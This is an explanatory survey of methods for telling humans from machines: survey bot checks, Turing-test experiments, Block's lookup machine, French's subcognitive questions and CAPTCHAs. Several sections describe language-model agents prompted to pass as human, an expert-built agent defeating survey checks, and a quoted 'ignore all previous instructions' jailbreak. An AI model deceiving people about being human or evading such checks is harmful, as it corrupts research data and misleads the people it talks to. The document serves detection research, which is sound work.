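# Testing whether an observed agent is human

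## What the test has to decide and how its errors are counted

A test for humanness is a procedure for deciding, by observing an agent, whether it is a human being or something acting in a human being's place. For example, a polling company running an online survey asks people to describe the most important problem facing their country, and a few minutes later it receives a clear, well-spelled paragraph with a log of clicks and keystrokes. The company cannot see who or what produced the paragraph, so it has to judge from the text and the log alone. It is an open question whether such evidence, or any other record of behaviour, can reliably separate people from the things that imitate them. Alan Turing posed a version of this question in 1950 as a game of typed conversation.

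A non-human agent is anything that acts in place of a person. It may be a script of a few lines, a simulated person, or a language-model agent, which is a program in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) reads a screen and chooses what to click and type. Survey researchers need to detect such agents because they publish what people think, and a program's answers don't show that. Platforms need to detect them because one operator can run many fake accounts that pose as separate people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists these "sockpuppets" among the main forms of online deception. Designers of AI systems that learn from people have the same need. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) describes a loop in which AI shapes human decisions and those decisions become training data for later AI.

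### Three meanings of "human"

Judging whether a test's verdicts are right requires a definition of "human", and the word can refer to three separate facts. A living human being may be present, at the keyboard or in front of the camera. The behaviour may come from a human-like mind, whatever that mind runs on. Or a person may have made the decisions that the behaviour expresses. In ordinary life the three go together, so people rarely notice that one can be true without the others. Adler and colleagues specify that by "person" they mean a human being, because the law also counts corporations as persons and some moral philosophers extend the word to other animals.

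In *Who Answered This Survey?* (2026), Yamil Velez sketches a case in which a person is present throughout a survey but a language model writes some of the answers. A store manager in Miami comes home from a long shift and opens an invitation to a survey that pays $2.50. He clicks through the first questions himself. When he reaches one that requires a written answer, he switches on the agent in his browser and tells it to finish. The model composes the answers from then on, and the manager's only decision is to hand over the job.

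In delegation, a real person lets an AI system supply some or all of the answers given in the person's name. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum with no clear cutoffs. At one end, a participant uses a model to translate the instructions or improve a sentence. At the other, the participant's agent clicks through the consent form and completes the whole questionnaire. Someone who holds an opinion and lets a model fix the grammar has plainly made the decision. It is much harder to classify someone who asks a model for three opinions and picks the best-sounding one, but a test that returns only "human" or "non-human" must still give that person one of the two labels.

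A remotely controlled bot reverses the manager's situation. A person elsewhere reads each message and chooses each reply, while software on the observed device does the typing and clicking. Some Twitter accounts are similarly mixed, partly automated and partly manual, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) note in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*.

A brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of one person's brain detailed enough to respond essentially as the original would, gives another pattern. It has no living body, but its mind is human-like by construction. Whether "a person" makes its decisions depends on whether one calls the emulation a person, which observation cannot settle.

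Velez's other example meets none of the criteria but looks convincing. A bot farm records a real woman taking a survey at her own pace, including her pauses and hovering. It then replays the recording with slight changes across hundreds of accounts, while a model supplies the answers. Velez says a data engineer might well flag the manager and miss the bot farm.

| Case | Living person present? | Human-like mind behind the behaviour? | Decisions made by a person? |
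|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's browser agent (delegation) | Yes | No | Only the decision to delegate |
| Bot steered by a person elsewhere | Not at the observed device | Yes, for the choice of words | Yes |
| Brain emulation (hypothetical) | No | Yes | Only if an emulation counts as a person |
| Bot farm replaying a recording | No | No | No |

Which column matters depends on who is running the test. A pollster cares about decisions, and a psychologist who measures reaction times cares about the mind that produced them. The operator of a website that allows one account per human cares about presence. Much of the research on fake accounts does not make this choice. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) notes that the field still has no agreed definition of a social bot, and that social scientists tend to define bots by the effects that interest them.

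### Two hypotheses, two errors

Once the meaning of "human" is fixed, the test has to decide between two hypotheses, that the agent is human or that it is not. Most tests compute a score and compare it with a threshold. If a higher score means "more human", the test accepts every agent above the threshold as human and rejects the rest.

The test can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a non-human agent as human, and the false acceptance rate is the share of non-human agents that the test passes. A false rejection is turning away a human, and the false rejection rate is the share of humans that the test turns away. Biometrics engineers use nearly the same terms. For example, the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a standard for devices such as fingerprint readers, uses "false accept rate" and "false reject rate". Papers on bot detection often use "false positive"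 instead, usually to mean a human flagged as a bot, which is a false rejection in the terms used here.

A stricter threshold lets fewer machines through but turns away more people. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser show how loosely researchers have chosen it. Botometer, for years the most popular bot detector in social science, gives a Twitter account a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most bot-like. One team set the threshold at 0.43 and another at 0.76, so an account with a score of 0.6 would have counted as a bot in the first study and a human in the second.

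### How much one observation proves

The likelihood ratio measures how useful an observation is as evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the agent is human, divided by its probability if the agent is not. A ratio of 1 means the observation carries no information, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of a machine. In a pilot study, Rilla and colleagues received answers with phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", which people hardly ever write about themselves. A thoughtful, fluent paragraph used to be fair evidence of an attentive person, but its ratio has moved towards 1 now that a bored respondent can produce one with a single instruction to a language model.

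The rule for using these ratios is Bayes' theorem, and its handiest form appears in a codebreaking paper that Turing wrote during the Second World War, which an editor later typeset as Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015). It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

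Turing's example is a man who died in bed. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds that this man did start at 1 to 4. Two thirds of heart-failure deaths happen in bed, against a quarter of other deaths, which gives a ratio of 8/3. The man's father died of heart failure (ratio 12/5), and the man's bedroom was on the ground floor (ratio 10). If the three facts are independent, their ratios multiply to 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. Turing admitted that the figures were made up.

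"Independent" here means that, among men who died of heart failure, knowing where the bedroom was does not change the chance that the man died in bed, and that the same holds among men who died of other causes. Tests for humanness often violate this condition. A designer who has taught an agent to type unevenly has probably also taught it to ignore hidden instructions, so multiplying overstates how much passing the second check adds.

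Turing also warned against considering too few explanations. In another example he calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that a cipher followed a certain rule, then called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two explanations when there were many others. In this field, the neglected explanation is delegation. A survey answer that neither a machine nor a person would be likely to produce alone may come from the two working together.

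### Why the base rate matters

The odds before the observation come from the base rate, the share of non-human agents among all agents tested. If a test's false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 5%, a human passes 95% of the time and a non-human agent 5% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of the agent being human. The probability that an agent that passes is human still depends heavily on the base rate, as the counts below for 10,000 agents show.

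| Share non-human | Humans accepted | Non-humans accepted | Human share of those accepted | Humans rejected | Non-humans rejected | Non-human share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 250 | 4,750 | 95% |
| 99% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5 | 9,405 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,405 | 5 | over 99.9% | 495 | 95 | 16% |

When half the agents are non-human, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of non-humans and wrongly rejects 5% of humans is right about 95% of the agents it accepts and 95% of those it rejects. When 99% are non-human, only about 16% of the agents it accepts are human, because 5% of the non-humans outnumber 95% of the humans. When only 1% are non-human, about 84% of the agents it rejects are human.

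Something like the last row may have happened in research on Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and could not find any that were. Their conclusion depends on their own judgment of which accounts were bots, and on a narrow definition of a social bot as an automated account that a malicious actor runs to manipulate public opinion. But if such accounts are rare enough, almost all the accounts that even a decent detector flags will belong to people.

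Combining several independent tests can overcome a low base rate of humans, but it also rejects more real people. If 99% of agents are non-human, the odds that a given agent is human are 1 to 99. Passing the 5% test raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is the 16% in the table. Passing a second independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, which raises the probability that the agent is human to about 78%. After three passes the probability is almost 99%, but rejecting anyone who fails any of the three tests turns away about 14% of real people.

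### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

Researchers often summarise a test's performance with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the test's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen human as more human than a randomly chosen non-human agent. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation of humans from non-humans gives 1.

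The AUC is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a deployed test uses one threshold. As *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* points out for medical tests, usefulness in practice depends on that threshold and the errors that come with it. A detector with a reasonable AUC can still miss most agents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had language-model agents imitate real respondents across three surveys, mostly using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. They then built a detector from simple features of a respondent's whole set of answers, such as how much the answers vary in length. Its average AUC was 0.75, meaning that it ranked three in four human-agent pairs correctly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of humans, it caught 27.7% of the agents' submissions, a false acceptance rate of about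 72%. At a 1% false rejection rate, the false acceptance rate was over 84%.

The AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on a collection in which about 40% of the accounts were bots, then resampled it so that bots made up 15%, an estimate for Twitter as a whole. The AUC stayed at 0.85. Another measure, which summarizes the share of flagged accounts that are bots across different thresholds, fell from 0.77 to 0.50 because the sample now contained a higher proportion of humans whom the same detector could wrongly flag.

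### Costs, and agents that try to pass

The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does, a point that *Comparing experimental conditions using modern statistics* makes about any choice between two conditions. Accepting an agent minimizes expected loss only if the odds that it is human exceed the harm of a false acceptance divided by the harm of a false rejection. If a fake respondent does ten times as much damage to a study as the loss of a real one, the odds must exceed 10 to 1. When half the agents are non-human, one pass on the 5% test is enough, since it gives odds of 19 to 1. When 99% are non-human, two independent passes give odds of less than 4 to 1, so the researcher needs a third. A website that would rather admit some bots than lock out a customer can accept much weaker evidence.

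A test's error rates depend on how hard impostors try to pass, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. The FIDO Alliance has separate test procedures for "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger or face, and for deliberate attacks, such as those using a fake fingerprint. Survey checks were originally built for the zero-effort case. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, their designers had inattentive or confused people in mind and did not prepare for an opponent that adapts.

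Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, combined five checks, including typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and rejected anyone who failed at least one. The checks rejected 2.4% of the 211 people who took the survey in person. They rejected every commercial agent that had only brief instructions on how to avoid detection. When the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent had more detailed instructions and a human's help, the checks rejected 66.7% of its completed surveys. The false acceptance rate was therefore a third, and a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 3. An expert who knew the checks and could practise against them built an agent that passed four of them every time. The expert did not try to defeat the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, because of its terms of use. Passing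 the other four checks therefore provides no evidence that a respondent is a person rather than that agent.

Zhang and colleagues find the expense somewhat reassuring. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That protects a low-paying survey from people who want the payment. It offers little protection from someone who wants to distort the results for political or commercial reasons, and who might consider $6.23 a low price for each false opinion.

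## Judging by conversation

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes a conversation game that starts with a man and a woman. They sit out of sight of a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator, and answer typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the judge. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the judge is wrong as often as before.

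Turing had the players type so that the judge could not use their voices or looks, which have no bearing on whether a machine thinks. That rule removes useful evidence for someone who only wants to know whether a human is present. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100 but more like a human's answer than an instant, correct one would have been.

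Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, although people often treat the figure as the pass mark. Turing's actual criterion was the comparison with the man's success rate.

### One witness or two

In the three-party form of the test, the judge talks to a human and a machine and says which is the human. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. This is closer to ordinary life, where people rarely have messages from a known human to compare with a stranger's.

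The three-party form gives cleaner results than the two-party form. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why it should also be harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine with a real person rather than an imagined one, and the judge knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In the two-party form, a judge may wrongly assume that nearly everyone is human. Because each three-party game pairs one human with one machine, the share of games in which judges pick the human estimates the AUC, and each wrong verdict is both a false acceptance and a false rejection.

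Most of the early experiments with language models used two parties. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a model. Players were right in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a model, which is a false acceptance rate of 40%. In an earlier two-party study of their own, Jones, Bergen and two co-workers found that judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. These figures mean little without knowing how often judges called real people human, since a judge who calls everyone human will pass every machine. When other researchers ran the three-party game with models of that generation, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

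### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen released their three-party results as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them in May 2026. They preregistered the work, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They ran the same experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and on 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

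Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw a split screen with one conversation on each side, sent the first message to each witness and had five minutes. No message could exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies based on message length, so that a long answer did not appear at once. At the end, the judge picked the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

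The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and returns stock phrases. ELIZA was included to check that judges could tell even a simple chatbot from a human. If they could not, a 50% score against a modern model would only show that they were guessing. All the language models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge they were human, recent news, and details of the game. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played the game with a longer "persona" prompt, with instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

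They later repeated the study with 205 Prolific participants and games that always lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
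| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real people it played against in both groups. LLaMa's 56% was not significantly different from chance. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. This limitation does little to help detection, because anyone who runs an impostor can write a prompt. It also no longer held in a later Finnish experiment, described below, where the model wrote its own persona.

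Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling.

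Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's prompt. These were among the less common strategies. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Judges who cited a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity were right more often than most, because models tend to know things that few people do. Jones and Bergen warn that the strange messages may not have caused the better results, since skilled judges may be more inclined to send them. The designer of an impostor can also prepare for a known jailbreak, so a jailbreak may lose its advantage once it is published.

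Undergraduates did better than Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over their fellow students in more than two thirds of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently made people better judges.

### What a 73% win rate shows

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games. If its side of the conversations had been statistically the same as a person's, that rate would have been near 50%, whatever the judges' habits. The judges therefore responded to a real difference but misread it. They were right in 27% of these games and would have been right in 73% if they had reversed every verdict. The likelihood ratio of being picked as the human was 27/73, or about 0.37, so a judge's vote for a witness was mild evidence that the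 witness was the machine.

Reversing the judges' verdicts is not a useful detection method, because it works only against this model with this prompt. Against ELIZA, the reversed verdicts would have been right 23% of the time. Across all the five-minute games, the judges were right 53% of the time, so anyone who reversed their verdicts without knowing which machine was playing would have been right less often.

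Jones and Bergen attribute the result to how judges decide. A judge compares each witness with ideas of how people and AIs behave, and a machine can fit the judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. GPT-4.5, instructed to play a slangy introvert, was casual and fallible. Its human opponents had no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if given the same ones.

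They also consider the objection that a machine which wins 73% of the time fails a test of indistinguishability because it is measurably different from people. They reply that people differ too, and that one human witness would also beat another if judges found that person's manner more convincing. This is a good answer when measuring how well the machine can deceive, but the objection still matters for detection, because a better judge could use any stable difference to identify the machine, including one that makes it seem more human to other judges.

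*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable a text is to a language model, was right in 89%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%.

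The persona prompt cut human accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. The text of the conversations therefore contained enough information to identify most of the machines that had fooled people. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

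GPTZero's accuracy also fell, from 89% to 77%, when it had to label single conversations without a human for comparison. If it made errors equally often on humans and machines, a verdict of "human" would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4. The 77% figure is optimistic for present use because the models it judged are now old and nobody had prompted or trained them to evade GPTZero.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a judge may fail to tell human text from AI text. The text may not contain a difference, or the judge may miss it. They used short written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and kept only correct answers. A simple statistical model then classified the answers as human or AI using twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation density. It was right 98.3%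 of the time with GPT-4's answers and 92.5% with GPT-5's.

Each of 3,824 people saw one human answer and one AI answer and had to identify either the human's or the AI's. When they looked for the human answer, their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is guessing, fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. When they looked for the AI answer, it fell from 1.36 to 0.77. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge. People still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users did somewhat better when looking for the AI answer, and they relied more on punctuation and typing errors.

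Zhao and colleagues did not ask GPT-5 to pass for human, so their 92.5% result applies only to a model without that instruction. An operator who told the model to drop commas and add typing errors would be changing the features that best distinguished its answers from human ones.

### Longer games, other languages and voices

Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the short ones. Judges facing GPT-5 with the persona prompt were right 41% of the time. The extra time may have helped judges slightly against LLaMa, whose win rate among Prolific judges was 56% in the long games and 65% in the short ones. But within the long games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Hager and colleagues also found that software judges did not improve steadily as conversations got longer.

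In May 2026, Finnish participants played still longer games against the newer GPT-5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because it would have been trained on less Finnish and because everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the written standard. They gave GPT-5.2 a description of the experiment, asked it to write a prompt, and used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Each judge asked at least three questions, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

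Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to show that judges were exactly at chance, since the true rate of correct verdicts among those who decided could plausibly be anything from about a third to two thirds. But the results do rule out the easy win Segersven and Henttonen had expected.

In 23 rounds of the game, a judge gave colloquial language as a reason for thinking that an answer came from a person. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other said, in slangy Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what people think. The judge decided that the slangy answer was the human's, but it came from the machine. In earlier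 versions of the game, in which people imitated members of other social groups, language had been the most reliable giveaway. Judges who probed the known strengths and weaknesses of language models did somewhat better than chance, but not significantly.

A judge who knows the person has another kind of evidence. Wellyanto and colleagues built a model of one co-author from ten years of private messages, then had the co-author's friends and colleagues chat with the co-author and the model together. These judges identified the co-author in 13 of 20 games. When the model competed instead with a friend imitating the co-author, judges chose the model in 7 of 10 games. With so few games, neither result differs reliably from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which imitations of a person's messages failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Knowing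 the person probably helps, but pollsters and website operators almost never know the people they are checking.

Researchers have studied group conversation less. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions among 17 people and 19 models in which every participant was both player and judge. Participants sometimes mistook models for people.

Speech still gives judges more evidence than text does. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse in speech, and human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly. Nine AI models acting as judges averaged 45%, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. In text, by contrast, the best software beat people by a wide margin. The speech systems tested date from early 2026 at the latest, and human judges' advantage may shrink as synthetic speech improves.

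As of late 2026, ordinary people cannot reliably detect a well-prompted language model in a typed chat of five to fifteen minutes, and in some conditions they do worse than chance. Software can still find differences that people miss, at least when the model has not been adapted to evade it. Expert judges remain largely untested. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, offering stronger incentives, and letting judges practise with feedback.

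### A machine that looks up its answers

A thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, suggests that even a judge who missed nothing in the text of a conversation could not tell whether the other party was human. Block used it to argue against the idea that sensible conversation is enough for intelligence.

Block points out that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. He imagines programmers listing all of them and keeping those in which one side's replies are sensible throughout. To stay consistent, they might write every reply as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it and types the next line from one of them. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations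 that begin with all three lines, and it continues this way for the rest of the hour. The machine will reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without understanding them. A person at the other end of the radio hears the question and decides what to answer, but nobody does this when the machine replies from its stored list. A judge who sees only the words cannot, even in principle, distinguish between a living Aunt Bertha at the keyboard, Aunt Bertha on a radio and the stored list. The judge would need evidence about where the replies come from.

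One of Block's replies to critics works for a test of intelligence but not for a test of whether a player is human. Critics objected that a stored list would contain nothing about recent events. Block answers that an intelligent person might not know about them either, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years. But a judge looking for an ordinary person alive today would count that ignorance as evidence against the player. To avoid this, the programmers would have to keep updating the list, which Block says is possible but much harder. Language models have a milder form of the problem, which Jones and Bergen addressed by putting recent news in the prompt.

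Philosophers still dispute what Block's machine proves about minds. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. But a detector working only from an hour of text can identify the machine only if its behaviour in that hour differs from a human's, and Block designed the machine so that it wouldn't.

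### Conversation as a proof

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber answered Block in 2007 by pointing to the size of the list, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversations. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, the judge sent about 11 messages to each witness. Even if the judge had only 100,000 possible messages each time, a full set of prepared replies would have to cover 10<sup>55</sup> conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. No such machine could exist, so a witness that converses well for that long must produce its replies in some more compact way.

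Shieber read the Turing test as what computer scientists call an interactive proof, an exchange in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier chooses questions that the prover can't predict, and a prover whose claim is false has a limited chance of passing each round. If that chance is one half, a false prover passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a million attempts. By asking more questions, the verifier can make the remaining doubt as small as necessary, though not eliminate it.

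Shieber wanted to prove that the player has a general ability to converse, which no feasible list of prepared answers could supply. The argument is a strong reply to Block, but it doesn't show that the player is human. Language models also have this ability, and they produce their replies from a store far smaller than Block's list, so passing the test rules out a lookup table but not a language model.

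An interactive proof of humanness would need questions on which a non-human agent has a known, limited chance of success. Nobody has established such a limit for conversation. The rounds would also have to be close to independent, but a model that can answer one personal question convincingly can usually answer the next. This may be why Jones and Bergen's judges gained so little from tripling the length of the game. A proof also has to accept true claims, but in 23% of the five-minute games against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, the human judges rejected the real person and chose the program.

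### Questions that only a human life would answer

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed questions of roughly the required kind. He called them "subcognitive" because they draw on associations that people pick up by living and use without noticing. One type asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star or a child's name for a teddy bear. Neither word exists, but English speakers tend to agree that "Flugly" suits the bear better than the star. Other questions ask people to rate dry leaves as hiding places or pens as weapons. French argued that many such ratings would reveal a machine that had not lived in the world with a body like ours.

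French's judge polls a sample of people beforehand and compares each player's answers with the results. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on the judge's own idea of what sounds human, which was the weakness Jones and Bergen found in their judges. A single rating provides almost no evidence, but a small, consistent difference between the answers of people and machines could add up to a large likelihood ratio over a long series, provided that each rating supplied new evidence.

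French's argument assumed that a machine could get these associations only by living. Language models can also learn them from text, because people's writing reflects their associations. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is why questions about human experience were so ineffective. The training data contain a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

The Finnish results support the same conclusion. In the 14 rounds in which judges looked for signs of a body in a real place, they did no better than chance. In the 73 rounds in which they looked for a personal self, with memories, tastes and routines, they were right only slightly more often than wrong. Segersven and Henttonen also describe a 2025 experiment with rock climbers, in which a model could reproduce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This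 experiment supports French's view, though it used an older model.

None of these experiments used French's method, which compares a long series of ratings with a poll of people. Their judges asked for a few plausible sentences, which is the task language models do best. A model that sounds right in every answer could still rate a hundred invented names differently from people as a group. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in written answers, where simple statistics distinguished models from people much better than human readers did. It is therefore too early to say that models can pass French's test, although they have removed the main reason for thinking they couldn't.

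A model can also match people in general without matching any particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a set of 19 studies by other researchers that modeled individuals using more than 500 of each person's survey answers. The models' answers to new questions correlated with the person's own at only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone who had a person's earlier ratings could use them to check whether the same person was still answering. For strangers, French's judge has only the poll, and an impostor's designer can run the same poll and train a model on the answers. The questions would become less useful if they didn't stay secret, but every test reveals them to the agent being tested.

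## Puzzles that people solve and machines should not

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a program generates and grades to decide whether a visitor to a website is a person. Each visitor gets a new puzzle, so a CAPTCHA, unlike Robert French's test, doesn't depend on secret questions. The name is a loose acronym for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart".

An online poll in 1999 showed why websites wanted such a test, as von Ahn, Blum and colleagues recount in *CAPTCHA* (2003). The technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with a program of their own. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Yahoo had a similar problem with programs that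 opened thousands of free email accounts a minute, so it began asking new users to read a distorted word, in a test designed by von Ahn's group.

### The formal definition

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that at least a share α of people can each pass with a probability greater than β. It must also be possible to turn any program that passes with a probability greater than η into a solution to a hard AI problem, meaning one that no existing program solves and that AI researchers agree is difficult. If α is 0.9, β is 0.95 and η is 0.01, at least nine in ten people would each pass more than 95% of the time, and a program that passed more than 1% of the time could be turned into a solution to the hard problem.

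This gives the test a stated limit on a machine's chance of success, which conversation lacks. But the limit rests on expert opinion about what current programs can do. Von Ahn and colleagues say nobody can prove that a program will fail a test people pass, because the brain, viewed as a mechanism, is itself a program that passes.

They also require the test's code to be public, so that an attacker knows everything except the random numbers behind each puzzle. Otherwise someone might write a program that passes without advancing AI. For example, they imagine a test that shows either a paragraph from a secret book or a computer-generated one, and asks whether it makes sense. Anyone who obtained the book could write a program that passed.

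"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes a "win-win situation" when a puzzle is based on an unsolved AI problem. If programs can't solve the puzzle, websites can use it to tell people from programs. If someone writes a program that can, they have solved a useful AI problem, though the website loses its protection and the benefit goes to other people.

A small gap between the success rates of people (β) and programs (η) can be enough, because the tester can set several puzzles and accept anyone who solves more than a certain number. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap quadruples it. A small gap is therefore hard to use in practice, because people have limited patience.

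### From distorted text to background scores

CAPTCHAs that used distorted text were the first to fail. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a program that broke one in 2003, the same year CAPTCHAs were formally defined. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that later neural networks read distorted text better than people do. Websites moved to grids of photographs in which the visitor had to select, for example, every picture containing flowers.

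Machine vision systems can now solve image puzzles too. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 shows an "I'm not a robot" checkbox and, if the visitor seems suspicious, an image grid. A 2024 system by Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer passed every reCAPTCHA v2 session it attempted. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) uses this result as its point of comparison.

Some designers turned to puzzles that need reasoning as well as recognition. In "Bingo", for instance, the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line. *CaptchaMind* (2026) notes that the best agents in 2025 solved only about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 such types. By early 2026, Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved Bingo 80–90% of the time and another type from the collection every time. They explain that an agent can break such a puzzle into small steps and check each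 one.

Services moved away from puzzles partly because solvers improved. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Broken Gates* that puzzles also drive customers away, and that a single puzzle provides less information than a whole visit. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle and instead scores each visit from 0 to 1 based on the visitor's behaviour and browser. By default, a site accepts scores of 0.5 or more. Ousat and colleagues surveyed the landing pages of about 350,000 websites and found one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 sites, 67% of which used reCAPTCHA v3.

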